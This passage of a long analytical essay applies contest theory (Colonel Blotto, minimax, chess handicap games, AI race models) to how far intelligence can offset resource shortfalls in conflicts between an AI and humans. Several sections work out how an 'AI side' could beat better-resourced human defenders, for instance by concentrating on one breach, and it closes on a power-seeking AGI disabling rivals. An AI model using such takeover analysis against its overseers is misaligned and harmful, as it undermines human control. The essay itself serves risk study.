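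Suppose the opponent spreads 10 units evenly over ten fronts and the other side foresees this. The other side can win six fronts by sending slightly more than 1 unit to each and none to the other four, so it needs just over 60% of the opponent's budget. With more fronts, a bare majority is closer to half of them, and the requirement falls towards 50%. Foreseeing an even split is therefore worth at most a doubling of resources.

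An AI side with 1 unit has far less than the 6 it needs. It could win six fronts only if the opponent left less than 1 unit in total on its six weakest fronts and so put more than 90% of its budget on the other four. Foresight alone can overcome a tenfold shortage only if the opponent plans very badly.

The result changes if one breach is enough, as in the earlier computer network example. The AI side then needs just over 1 unit, so in the ten-to-one example it is right at the threshold. With eleven fronts, an even split leaves the defender only 0.91 units on each, and the AI side gets through by sending everything to any one of them.

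Luck affects how much this concentration helps. Suppose each of the ten fronts follows the ratio form, the opponent has 1 unit on each, and the AI side needs one breach:

| Exponent on each front | AI side spreads its unit evenly | AI side sends its unit to one front |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 50% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 50% |

With an exponent of 1, ten small attacks are slightly better than one large attack. With an exponent of 2, small attacks almost always fail, so an attacker that knows to concentrate its resources does far better than one that doesn't.

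### The minimax argument

An opponent can protect itself from foresight by choosing its plan at random. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has a best way to randomise, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem. This secures it at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the other side does. The other side can likewise prevent it from averaging more.

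Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. In an example from Quanta Magazine, one player picks each move at random, with equal probability, and the other always plays rock. Each player wins a third of the rounds, and the other third are ties. A superhuman opponent would get the same result against the first player, because random moves have no pattern to detect.

This underlies an argument against expecting too much from superhuman strategy. If a conflict is zero-sum and both sides know all the options, a human side that randomises correctly gets at least the value of the game, however clever the AI is. The AI's intelligence can only help it play as well as the human side does.

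In *The Colonel Blotto game*, Roberson (2006) found this value for unequal budgets and three or more equally important fronts. Kovenock and Roberson (2010) set out the solution in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*. If the weaker side has a fraction f of its opponent's budget, and f is above 2/n, where n is the number of fronts, it wins on average a share f/2 of the fronts. In the ten-to-one example, that share is 5%.

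With 40 fronts, for instance, the stronger side sends each front a random amount between 0 and 0.5 units, and the amounts always add up to 10. The AI side sends nothing to about 90% of the fronts and random amounts in the same range to the rest. It contests four fronts on average and wins half of them. Kovenock and Roberson call this a "guerrilla warfare" strategy.

Against an opponent that plays this way, 0.1 units win a front 20% of the time and 0.2 units win it 40% of the time. Any way of spending 1 unit therefore wins two fronts on average, as long as no front gets more than 0.5. A naive AI side that spreads its unit evenly does as well as a brilliant one. The AI side needs to randomise only because an opponent that predicted an even spread could beat it on every front.

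When the fronts are few, the weaker side does worse. Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, gives its share as 2/n − 2/(n² × f) when f is between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n. For the AI side this means:

| Number of fronts | Average share the AI side wins |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0% |
| 11 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 4.4% |
| 20 or more | 5% |

(The zero for ten fronts assumes that the opponent wins ties.)

If winning a war takes a majority of fronts, an opponent with ten times the AI side's resources can split them evenly across the fronts, announce its plan and still win for certain. Winning 5% of the fronts therefore doesn't give the AI side a 5% chance of winning the war.

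### How much a scout is worth

The Dutch Ministry of Defence gave researchers a related problem, about a drone that spots enemy troops on their way to a front. Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, model a single front where each side's spending has to match its budget only on average. Without a scout, the weaker side's chance is half the ratio of the budgets, or 5% in the ten-to-one example. (The earlier case of a favourite that varies its performance between 0 and 20 is the same game.)

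Now suppose the weaker side has a scout that sometimes sees how much its opponent has sent. After a sighting, the weaker side either matches that amount exactly, which wins the front because ties go to the weaker side, or sends nothing. If the scout succeeds at least one time in ten, the AI side's chance rises to 10%, and better scouting doesn't raise it further.

The stronger side limits the damage by sending 10 units every time instead of randomizing. The scout then reports only what the AI side already knows, and the AI side's budget lets it match 10 units only one time in ten. In this model, perfect foresight helps the AI side exactly as much as doubling its budget.

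### Replies to the minimax argument

One reply is that finding the right strategy takes intelligence. Borel solved the game for three fronts and equal budgets in 1921, but the solution for many fronts and unequal budgets took another 85 years. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, theorists have found exact strategies only for three fronts in the version where the side that takes a majority of fronts wins. This reply matters most when the two sides have similar resources. A side with more than twice its opponent's budget needs no mathematics, because it can guarantee a majority by splitting its budget evenly across the fronts.

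People also often play badly, and a minimax strategy may fail to exploit their mistakes. The forum post *rock paper scissors is not solved in practice* suggests a compromise in which the player picks one of the opponent's past moves at random and plays whatever beats it. If the opponent plays rock 30% of the time, paper 45% and scissors 25%, this wins 35.5% of rounds and loses 32.3%. Always playing scissors would win 45% and lose 30%, but an opponent who noticed could then win every round.

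*Not Yet* (2026) provides some evidence from a Colonel Blotto tournament with nine fronts and a budget of 100, in which people outperformed language models. It classifies entries by depth of reasoning, with an even split as level 0 and each higher level responding to the one below. The most successful players chose the right depth rather than the greatest, since a player who overestimates opponents' sophistication prepares for plans that nobody uses. The language models relied on standard allocation patterns poorly suited to the tournament. Exploiting real opponents therefore takes knowledge of how they think as well as skill at solving the game.

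A more serious objection is that the minimax theorem's guarantee covers only the options in the model. A defender who randomises perfectly over ten known entry points has no protection at an eleventh that only the attacker knows about. This is the problem, discussed earlier, of ideas the other side cannot reach.

The value of the game may also be low. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* covers the case where an attacker needs one breach and a defender must hold every front. With n fronts, the defender does only as well as it would on a single front against an attacker with n times the budget. In the ten-to-one example, an attacking AI side succeeds 50% of the time with ten fronts and 95% of the time with a hundred, so the human side can guarantee itself only a 5% chance of holding all hundred. As in the scouting model, these figures assume that budgets have to hold only on average. With strict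 budgets and ten fronts, the defender could just barely hold them all.

The AI side needs little intelligence to achieve this, because its best strategy is to pick one front at random and send everything there. The advantage comes from the rule for winning, and it reverses if the AI side has to defend. If the AI side has 1 unit and must protect ten data centres against an attacker with 10 units, it keeps all ten only 0.5% of the time.

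### Noisy fronts

Good allocation is easier when luck helps decide who wins each front. According to Kovenock and Roberson, Lawrence Friedman showed in 1958 that when each front follows the ratio form with m = 1, both sides do best to divide their budgets in proportion to the fronts' values, with no need to randomise. In the ten-to-one example, the weaker side then wins 9.1% of the total value, compared with at most 5% in Colonel Blotto.

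Fan and colleagues extend this to the contests described earlier, in which the prize depends on how many fronts a side wins. All fronts are alike, and the exponent on each is at most 1, so each extra unit of effort on a front adds less to the chance of winning it than the one before. A side therefore gains by moving effort from a heavily covered front to a lightly covered one. If the opponent spreads its effort evenly, the best reply is to do the same.

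Their stricter limit on the exponent, 2/(n + 1), matters only when the sides also choose how much to spend in total. The budgets in the ten-to-one example are fixed, so both sides spread evenly as long as the exponent is at most 1.

Since an even split is easy to find, allocation skill adds little here unless the opponent ignores it. Suppose two sides have 3 units each, there are three fronts with an exponent of 0.5, and whoever wins at least two fronts gets the prize. If one side splits its budget evenly, the result depends on its opponent's split:

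| Opponent's split | Opponent's chance | Equivalent multiplier for the even side |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 46% | 1.3 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 30% | 3 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0% | Unlimited |

The last row describes an opponent that has made it impossible to win, whatever the other side does.

In Fan and colleagues' model, a multiplier on effort is valuable even though allocation skill adds almost nothing. The model allows effort to be cheaper for one side. If effort costs one side a tenth as much as the other, both sides spend the same amount of money and split it evenly across the fronts, but the side with cheaper effort wins each front 76% of the time and a majority of fronts 85% of the time.

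The result holds only for a narrow range of exponents when the sides can choose their budgets. With 51 fronts, the exponent can be at most about 0.04, and at that limit a side that puts in ten times its opponent's effort on a front wins it only 52% of the time. For higher exponents, Fan and colleagues prove that under majority rule with an odd number of fronts, sufficiently unequal players have no predictable spending plans that both would keep to. If the larger effort always wins a front, as in Colonel Blotto, an even split is no longer part of the solution.

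The fronts also have to be alike. Suppose only one of ten fronts matters, and the AI side knows which but its opponent doesn't. With m = 1, the opponent spreads its 10 units evenly, the AI side sends its 1 unit to the front that matters, and each side has a 50% chance of winning there. Knowing where to fight is worth a multiplier of 10 with ten possible fronts and 100 with a hundred. The advantage disappears once the opponent finds out which front matters.

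*Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) studies a less extreme version without luck on the fronts. The side with fewer resources knows what each front is worth, while its opponent knows only the probabilities. This information always improves the result the weaker side can guarantee, but how much depends on that side's strength.

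### When new inputs remove the limit

A multiplier on effort can grow without limit, whereas better allocation can recover only what a side would otherwise waste. The gain from allocation can also become unlimited if an intelligent side discovers an input its opponent lacks.

If effective effort is again √(x × y) and the AI side finds a way to produce y at a hundredth of the usual price, it gets √(0.5 × 50), or 5, by spending half its budget on each input. An opponent with ten times the budget who splits it perfectly also gets 5, so the contest is even. If the price falls by a factor of k, the AI side's multiplier is √k, which has no upper limit. But if the opponent copies the discovery, both sides have the same multiplier and the AI side is back to 9.1%.

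Making one input cheaper helps less when another input is a bottleneck. If every aircraft needs a pilot and the AI side learns to make aircraft for nothing, it can spend its whole budget on pilots instead of half. Its effective effort doubles but can't rise further until it finds a substitute for pilots.

Kovenock and Roberson analyse an input that strengthens every front at once, such as a new weapons system or a command centre. Suppose there are ten fronts, each worth 8 to the side that puts in more effort there. A system that provides 5 units of effort on every front costs 10, while buying those units separately would cost 50. If only one side can buy the system, it gains 40 on average after costs, which equals the saving, and its opponent gains nothing. Without the system, competition would leave both sides with no gain on average. Software that a side can copy to every front at almost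 no cost would have a similar effect.

An intelligent side might also open new fronts. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) lets both sides add fronts before a Colonel Blotto game begins. The stronger side never does so, but the weaker side does if it is weak enough, because extra fronts stretch its opponent's forces.

How much adding fronts helps the AI side depends on what counts as winning. If the measure is the share of fronts won, then in the ten-to-one example, going from ten fronts to twenty raises the AI side's share from nothing to 5%, and adding more has no further effect. If the AI side needs to win only one front, each new front works like an increase in its budget, and its chance of success approaches 100% as the number of fronts grows.

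## How data could tell the accounts apart

An effort multiplier, a more decisive contest and better allocation can all give the AI side the same chance of winning a single contest. They differ in how that chance changes with resources, so telling them apart requires observing the same two sides compete with different amounts of resources.

### The log-odds test

Suppose an AI side meets the same opponent many times, and an experimenter changes the ratio of their resources between matches. The experimenter then plots the AI side's log-odds of winning against the logarithm of the resource ratio. In the ratio form, the points lie on a straight line with slope m. Repeating the exercise with a more intelligent AI side gives a second line, and each account predicts a different change:

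- A multiplier of a shifts the line to the left by ln a and leaves its slope alone, because the AI side now needs fewer resources for the same chance.
- A more decisive contest makes the line steeper. The line turns about the point where resources are equal, which stays at even odds.
- Better allocation shifts the line to the left, but only until the AI side wastes nothing. Further intelligence then has no effect.
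- Fewer errors on the AI side make the line slightly steeper, by a factor of about 1.4 at most if both sides were equally noisy before.

With m = 1 to begin with, the AI side's chances of winning are:

| Change on the AI side | 1 unit against 10 | Equal resources | 10 units against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| Multiplier of 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Exponent rises to 2 | 1.0% | 50% | 99% |
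| No noise of its own | 3.6% | 50% | 96% |
| Perfect allocation against a 90/10 split | 14% | 63% | 94% |

The plotted line can also bend at its ends. If the AI side has some ideas its opponent could never have, its line levels off on the left, where the AI side has few resources. Irreducible noise flattens the line at both ends.

### Why equal resources are not enough

At equal resources, the log-odds are m × ln a, so a win record gives only that product. Suppose the AI side wins 91% of its matches at equal resources, which is odds of ten to one. Very different pairs of numbers fit that record:

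| Multiplier a | Exponent m | Chance at equal resources | Chance with 1 unit against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 91% | 76% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 3.2 | 2 | 91% | 9.1% |

Matches at a second resource ratio would narrow this down if the ratio form holds, but no number of further matches at equal resources would. The simplest method is to reduce the stronger side's resources until each side wins half the time. If that happens when the AI side has a fifth of its opponent's resources, its multiplier is 5, whatever the exponent.

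### The problem of units

Resources come in units such as dollars or soldiers, but intelligence has no natural unit. The usual substitute is a rating calculated from win rates. An Elo gap is about 174 × m × ln a, so it depends on the same product, m × ln a, as the win record. The rule that another 400 points multiplies the odds by ten is therefore true by definition and isn't evidence about the returns to intelligence. Regan and Haworth point out that only the differences between ratings are meaningful.

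Testing whether returns to intelligence are high, or whether they diminish, requires a measure of intelligence that does not come from the contest itself. The Hex experiments used training compute, and the military studies used aptitude tests. The quality of a chess player's moves is another candidate, but it does not rise evenly with rating. *Sliding-Scale Problems* (Regan, 2018) measured how often players of each rating found the better of two reasonable moves. Designers of school tests expect such a curve to be S-shaped, with the chance of a right answer rising fastest at some middling level of ability. Regan found only the left half of an S, which was still getting steeper at the top of the human range, as if its steepest point were near a rating of 3500. An extra 100 points therefore goes with a larger improvement in move choice for a grandmaster than for a club player, even though a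 100-point gap predicts the same win rate at every level.

The log-odds test avoids part of the problem. Each line compares the same two sides throughout, so the scale for intelligence does not affect whether two lines are parallel. The limit on allocation is harder to establish, because if the lines stop moving, an observer needs outside evidence that the AI side was still becoming more intelligent.

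### Estimating contests from real data

Economists have tried less often to estimate contest success functions than to derive them. Jia and colleagues explain why it is hard.

Effort is usually unobserved, so researchers use something they can count instead. Studies of war have used casualties or the number of personnel, which leave out morale and logistics. Random errors in such a measure flatten the fitted line, and researchers may mistake this for a low exponent. In chess, for example, Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, used about 4.1 million Lichess games to predict results from rating differences. Accurate ratings would have given a coefficient of 1, but the estimate was 0.85, which Pav attributes to random errors of about 58 points in the rating differences.

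The course of a contest also affects effort. Basketball teams rest their best players once a game is decided, and may try less hard once they have secured a playoff place or have no hope of one. In a study of the NBA, Hao Jia therefore excluded every game with a gap of 20 points or more after three quarters, and every regular-season game after 31 March. Most wars don't provide enough cases to exclude some in this way.

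If the AI side wins every match, there is no best estimate of its effort multiplier, because a larger multiplier always fits the record better. To get an estimate, the experimenter has to handicap the AI side until it sometimes loses.

Even good data may not show which curve is right. Jia and colleagues report that the ratio form, the logit (Hirshleifer's difference form) and the probit are "practically indistinguishable". In the 1960s, one comparison of the logit and probit found that the probit did considerably better on three data sets, while another found that the logit did better on all six of its data sets. A later survey concluded that telling the two apart would take an unrealistic amount of data.

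This matters little for close contests and a great deal for lopsided ones. The ratio form with m = 1 and its closest equivalent with normal noise give these chances:

| Weaker side's share of its opponent's resources | Ratio form | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 1/100 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.007% |

Results from fairly even contests could fit both columns equally well and still leave a fourteenfold disagreement about the most extreme case.

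### Differences that are only relabelling

Some accounts describe the same contest in different words, so no data can tell them apart. Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest "additive"?*, work out when a contest is equivalent to one in which performance is effort plus luck. Two contests are equivalent if relabelling effort, luck and performance, while keeping each in the same order, turns one into the other. The same side then wins both contests in every case.

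The simplest example is a contest that multiplies effort by luck, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the winner. If the costs of effort and the distribution of luck are relabelled in the same way, the players face the same choices in the multiplicative and additive contests.

Giebe and Gürtler prove that a contest is equivalent to the benchmark exactly when the rate at which extra effort can replace luck is the product of two terms, one that depends only on effort and one that depends only on luck. The formula e × luck meets this condition because its rate is luck/e. The search model also meets it, but the formula e + luck + e × luck² does not.

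Several of the choices discussed so far are therefore matters of wording:

- whether luck adds to effort or multiplies it, as long as the modeller is free to relabel effort;
- whether intelligence multiplies effort or makes it cheaper, if the sides can spend what they like;
- whether a cleverer side has ten times as many ideas or keeps only the best of every ten.

The value of m on its own also belongs on this list. Squaring the measure of effort halves the exponent, so "m = 2" has no definite meaning until we specify how to measure effort. But if two pairs of players compete with the same resources on the same scale, and one pair's line is steeper, relabelling the resources cannot make the lines parallel.

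Making one side steadier is also a real difference. A steady side's bad days are better than an erratic side's, but its good days are worse, and no relabelling that preserves order can make it better on both.

The equivalence is also limited in practice because it requires relabelling luck as well as effort. Suppose an organiser wants contestants to try as hard as possible, and luck follows an exponential distribution. If luck adds to effort, any set of prizes that gives nothing to the last contestant works equally well, but if the same luck multiplies effort, a single large prize for the winner works best.

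### Chess players who start without a queen

Chess comes closest to the log-odds test, because strong players have long given weaker ones "odds" by starting without some of their pieces. The pieces are the resources, and ratings from games with equal material measure the gap in skill. Removing a piece before the game also avoids the feedback problem, since the missing piece is not a result of bad play.

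*When do brains beat brawn in chess* (titotal, 2023) describes an amateur's games against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs. The blogger titotal had a rating of about 1100 and Stockfish one of about 3549, which implies a chance of 1 in 1.3 million at equal material. Handicaps changed this completely:

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
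| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games |
| Rook | 1 win in about 50 games |

By the traditional count (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), a full set of pieces is worth 39, and Stockfish without its bishops had 33. If this count measures resources, an even contest at 33 against 39 gives Stockfish a multiplier of only 1.18. For that multiplier to produce odds of a million to one at equal material, the exponent would have to be about 84. With that multiplier and exponent, titotal should lose to a queenless Stockfish about once in 3,000 games, but titotal lost one in ten. Either piece values are a poor measure of resources, or a rating gap of 2,400 points is too large to convert into odds, or both.

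The experiment also measured the wrong kind of skill. Stockfish looks for the best move against a perfect reply, so it does not try to exploit a weak opponent. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero has since produced programs for playing at a handicap, most of them trained for the purpose. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that at queen odds in blitz, where each player has a few minutes, a person needs a Lichess rating of 2767 for an even score when the program has white and 2607 when it has black. Kaufman is a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, and helps run the programs.

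In November 2025, the rook-odds program played 31 slow games against 17 players in Jerusalem, with prize money as an incentive for the players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 18 wins for the program, 8 draws and 5 losses. The players' average rating was 2166, and the program performed like a player rated 2321. It kept positions complicated until its opponents made mistakes, and everyone who beat it played with at least 97% accuracy by Lichess's measure. The post estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2400 for an even match in slow chess at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds.

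The program does even better when people have less time. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, a performance rating of about 2909. The program played at blitz speed in both settings, so most of the 600-point difference comes from the time its opponents had to think. Thinking time is therefore a second resource, and its effect can't be measured by varying only the pieces.

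In a 2026 blitz challenge, the chess program Leela gave up its queen in return for one of its opponent's knights. It scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters, who hold the title below grandmaster. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that with slightly more time, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong achieved a winning score, 20 to 14.

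With an extra queen, a player rated 1100 easily beat Stockfish, while many masters cannot beat the specialised program with the same advantage. A rating from games at equal material does not predict how well a program plays with less material than its opponent. One number for intelligence may therefore not be enough for the log-odds test, because training a program to play with less material can move the line by itself.

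### Whether a handicap matters more among stronger players

If a multiplier were the whole story, a missing knight would cost the same number of Elo points at every level. If skill makes contests more decisive, it should cost more among strong players. Kaufman's estimates, which titotal quotes, rise steeply:

| Level | Elo value of a knight |
|---|---|
| Weaker player near international master level | about 1,000 |
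| 2400 against 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 against 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 against 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 against 900 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-olds | about 50 |

Kaufman explains that weak players are likely to blunder away a piece or more anyway, so an extra knight at the start has little effect on who wins. These are a grandmaster's judgements from long experience of such games, not measurements.

Regan's data from ordinary games support the same conclusion. Players rated close to 2000 score about 70% when a chess program evaluates their position as one pawn ahead, which is equivalent to a rating advantage of about 150 Elo points. Expected score follows an almost perfect S-curve as the advantage grows, apart from a small chance of throwing away a won game. This is Hirshleifer's difference form, with pawns as the unit. (The ratio form would look much the same, because even a missing queen changes the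 ratio of material by less than a quarter.) *Sliding-Scale Problems* reports that the curve gets steeper as both players' ratings rise, so an extra pawn that means little to a beginner might decide a game for a world champion.

In *Magnus and the Turkey Grinder* (Regan, 2016), a difference in rating between the two players only shifts the curve left or right, as a multiplier would. The skill of the two players together sets the curve's slope, so chess seems to need both accounts.

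How much the slope changes is less certain. Regan (2015) wrote in *Depth of Satisficing* that the curve flattens "only a little" for weaker pairs. The estimates also depend on which program judges the positions. Komodo's valuations give a steeper curve than Stockfish's for players rated 2000 and a flatter one for players rated 1750.

Matches between programs give a value for a pawn at the top of the scale. In *Some handicap results and conclusions*, Kaufman had Komodo play itself about 400 times at each handicap. Removing the pawn in front of the king's bishop lowered White's performance by 390 points and Black's by 668. The average, which cancels out the advantage of moving first, is about 530. Pav's estimate for an average pawn in human games on Lichess is only 68. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the pawn Kaufman removed protects the king, and players in real games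 often give up a pawn to get a better position.

In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze (2022) finds the opposite. Hintze had Stockfish play itself at 20 search depths, with 21 choices of missing pieces. Removing a piece lowered the Elo ratings of versions that searched only a few moves ahead more than those of versions that searched deeply. Hintze suggests that the deeper-searching versions are better at saving a draw. The result is hard to weigh because the raw ratings ran from about −2,500 to 5,000, and Hintze had to convert them to a realistic scale with fitted curves. A program that searches two moves ahead also always detects an attack on a piece, so it may be a poor model of a human beginner.

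A handicap probably matters more among stronger human players. A beginner with an extra queen, for example, may still lose it. So in a contest between an AI and people, the value of the human side's extra resources depends on how well people use them.

### What chess leaves out

The rules of chess fix the players' options. Neither player can invent a new piece, for example, so chess games cannot show whether intelligence finds new inputs. Chess therefore probably understates what intelligence could do in a war or a market.

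Both players also see the whole board, so neither can gain from scouting or secrecy. Chess has no dice, so all the luck comes from the players' own errors, which better play can remove. Regan's curve for players rated 2000 levels off about 2.5 percentage points short of certainty, but that gap is not irreducible noise, because weaker players more often fail to win from winning positions.

Chess also allows only a narrow range of resources, so it has no equivalent of the ten-to-one example. A player with a tenth of the usual material would have little more than a king and a knight, which cannot force checkmate.

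### An experiment with AI agents

AI agents could supply the missing data, since an experimenter can vary their resources and capability separately. The contest might be a simulated market or a strategy game in which each side has a budget. In *ArtifactArena*, language models design fighting robots under equal limits on size and mass, and an experimenter would only have to make those limits unequal.

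Suppose an experimenter tests five models of different capability at seven resource ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. The experimenter should measure capability outside the contest, for example by training compute or scores on unrelated tasks. Thinking time during a match should stay fixed, because it could count as either intelligence or a resource.

Five models make 15 pairings, including each model against itself. Matches between copies of one model show whether the line gets steeper as both sides improve. Matches between different models show how far a gap in capability shifts the line. With 400 matches for each pairing and ratio, the experiment would need 42,000 in total. Each set of 400 would estimate the log-odds to within about 0.2 where the sides are even, but only to within about 1 where one side wins 1% of the time, so it would be better to run most of the matches near each pairing's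 break-even point.

The experimenter should repeat the test in several games. Giebe and Gürtler show that two contests that are not equivalent can still lead to the same behaviour under one distribution of luck, so a test in a single setting could miss a real difference.

Two further changes would cover what chess leaves out. Deciding a known share of matches by coin toss would show whether the analysis can correctly estimate irreducible noise. Letting agents write their own tools, or buy inputs that the designer did not list, would test the limit on gains from better allocation. With a fixed list of options, the lines for the most capable models should bunch together as they approach perfect allocation. If the lines keep moving to the left when agents can add to the list, the new options are probably why.

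## What arguments about AI risk assume about intelligence and winning

Until someone runs experiments like that, people who argue about AI risk have to assume how intelligence affects the chance of winning. Some write down a formula, while others rely on analogies that could fit several formulas.

These arguments also discuss different contests. In a race between developers, people run both sides, and the winner is the first to build an advanced AI. In a conflict between AI and humans, the AI is a contestant. A company could win the race and then lose control of the AI it had built. The exponent, the multiplier and the amount of luck could all differ between the two contests, so an estimate from one does not carry over to the other.

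### Races between states

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a research capability x, which depends on things like its GDP and military spending, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows research, so a state's performance is x − s, and:

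p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(m × [(x2 − s2) − (x1 − s1)]))

This is Hirshleifer's difference form. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

A higher m usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more. Suppose two equally capable states start at full safety, and one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% if m is 1, but to 73% if m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states do not know their rival's capability, the risk of disaster rises with m unless it is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that the risk is higher at extremely high m than at m close to zero.

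They don't measure m, but suggest it is high when researchers are confident about what a project needs. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing key results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States then spent heavily on speed despite fears about safety. The example fits the theory, but the war could also explain the hurry.

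The model has no separate term for the intelligence of a state's AI tools, and its implications depend on where one adds it. Suppose that x is the logarithm of effective effort, so that a multiplier of a adds ln a to it. Take the limit where m is extremely high, capabilities are public, and a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1 to the loser, compared with 1 for winning. If the leader is ahead by 0.45, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Different uses of the same AI would then have very different effects:

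- A multiplier of 1.6 for the leader widens the gap to 0.92, and the leader can afford full safety.
- The same multiplier for the laggard puts it just ahead of the former leader, by about 0.02, and disaster becomes about 98% likely.
- The same multiplier for both states changes nothing.

If AI instead made research more predictable, it would raise m, which is usually dangerous. It might also help each state discover what its rival can do. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety to win when they learn that they are close. In one example in the paper, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher.

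### Whether states would agree to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a similar formula to ask when states would choose to stop developing superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner's chance of winning is:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and GDP, and σ is technological uncertainty. A state that races gains 0.15 in capability over one that pauses, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

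Because Δ combines intelligence with resources, the model treats a poor state with brilliant researchers the same as a rich state with ordinary ones. It therefore cannot be used to answer the question in the ten-to-one example.

The decision to pause depends on the cost of catastrophe, measured relative to the value of winning safely. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give these minimum costs:

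| Uncertainty σ | Pauses if its rival also pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

More uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain, because states gain less by racing. Intelligence that reduced this uncertainty (σ) would therefore push both states towards racing. Intelligence that multiplied the front-runner's effort would have a mixed effect. As its lead grows, the front-runner becomes willing to pause whatever the cost of catastrophe. But with σ = 0.1, the minimum cost of catastrophe at which the laggard joins a pause rises from 1.6 to as much as 4.2, because the laggard has more to gain by overtaking a rival that has stopped.

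Irreducible noise would also change the results. As σ approaches zero, a state that pauses while an equal rival races is certain to lose, so no finite damage from a catastrophe would be enough to make it pause. If a coin toss decided 20% of races whatever the states did, damage of about 22 would be enough.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formula, however, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so the model leaves out the possibility that nobody succeeds, and σ measures luck in who wins.

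### Races that nobody may win

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, allow for that possibility. They model teams trying to invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can solve problems as broadly as a human can. With e for investment as before, a team's chance is:

p1 = A1 × e1 / (D1 + e1 + e2)

A is the highest chance the team could ever have, given its knowledge and technology, and D is the difficulty of the research. They call this an all-pay contest because teams spend effort whether they win or lose. Luck still affects who wins, unlike in the all-pay auction described earlier.

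Each team invests as much as it can to raise its chance of success, as long as it does not expect to lose money. If each unit of investment costs c and success is worth 1, the team with the highest A/c − D invests exactly that amount, and everyone else stays out. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the race will never have many serious competitors, which they consider good news for safety.

Intelligence could raise A or lower c. Suppose a team has A = 0.4, c = 0.1 and D = 2. It invests 2 units and succeeds 20% of the time. Doubling A or halving c makes the team invest 6 units and is equally effective at keeping rivals out. But doubling A raises the chance of success to 60%, while halving c raises it only to 30%. Cheaper effort alone can never raise the chance above 40%, because the team's knowledge still limits it. Better AI tools would therefore bring AGI much closer if they raised A, but would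 mainly determine who attempts it if they lowered c.

The prediction that only one team will compete also depends on the teams' aims. Suppose the better team has A = 0.8 and its rival 0.7, with the same c and D. If both maximise their chance of success, the better team invests 6 units and the rival nothing. If the better team maximises profit instead, it invests about 0.9 units and the rival invests 4.1. The better team then has a 10% chance of success and the rival 41%. Naudé and Dimitri thought that perhaps half a dozen teams could seriously compete, which suggests that real teams are either very evenly matched or not all maximising their chance of success.

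### An economic lead instead of a victory

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models two rival economies with AGI but does not use a contest success function. AI raises the productivity of labour, and the result is a gap in income per person, not a probability of winning. If α is capital's share of output, then:

log income gap = α × capital gap + (1 − α) × (technology gap + deployment gap)

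All gaps are in logarithms, and deployment means how widely each economy uses its AI. With α = 1/3, a tenfold lead in technology multiplies relative income by about 4.6 before capital adjusts.

The lead can then grow, because wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology, and higher income pays for more computers. Sytsma finds that these feedbacks can make an early lead permanent even without an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Under other assumptions, the follower catches up by copying the leader. In a contest model, intelligence first acts as an effort multiplier, and the advantage it gives gradually becomes an advantage in resources.

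To predict who would win a conflict, a reader has to add a contest success function to Sytsma's model. Sytsma uses a 100-fold income gap to identify extreme cases of dominance. If income measured effort, that gap would give the leader a 99% chance of winning at m = 1 and 91% at m = 0.5. Irreducible noise could lower both figures. Sytsma also assumes that each bloc can deploy its AGI reliably, so the model does not cover a conflict between a bloc and its own AI.

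### Conflicts between AIs

In a draft posted to an online forum, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first power-seeking AGI would be able to disable the second. They convert intelligence, computing power and material resources into time. The first AGI succeeds if:

attack time < lag time + defence time

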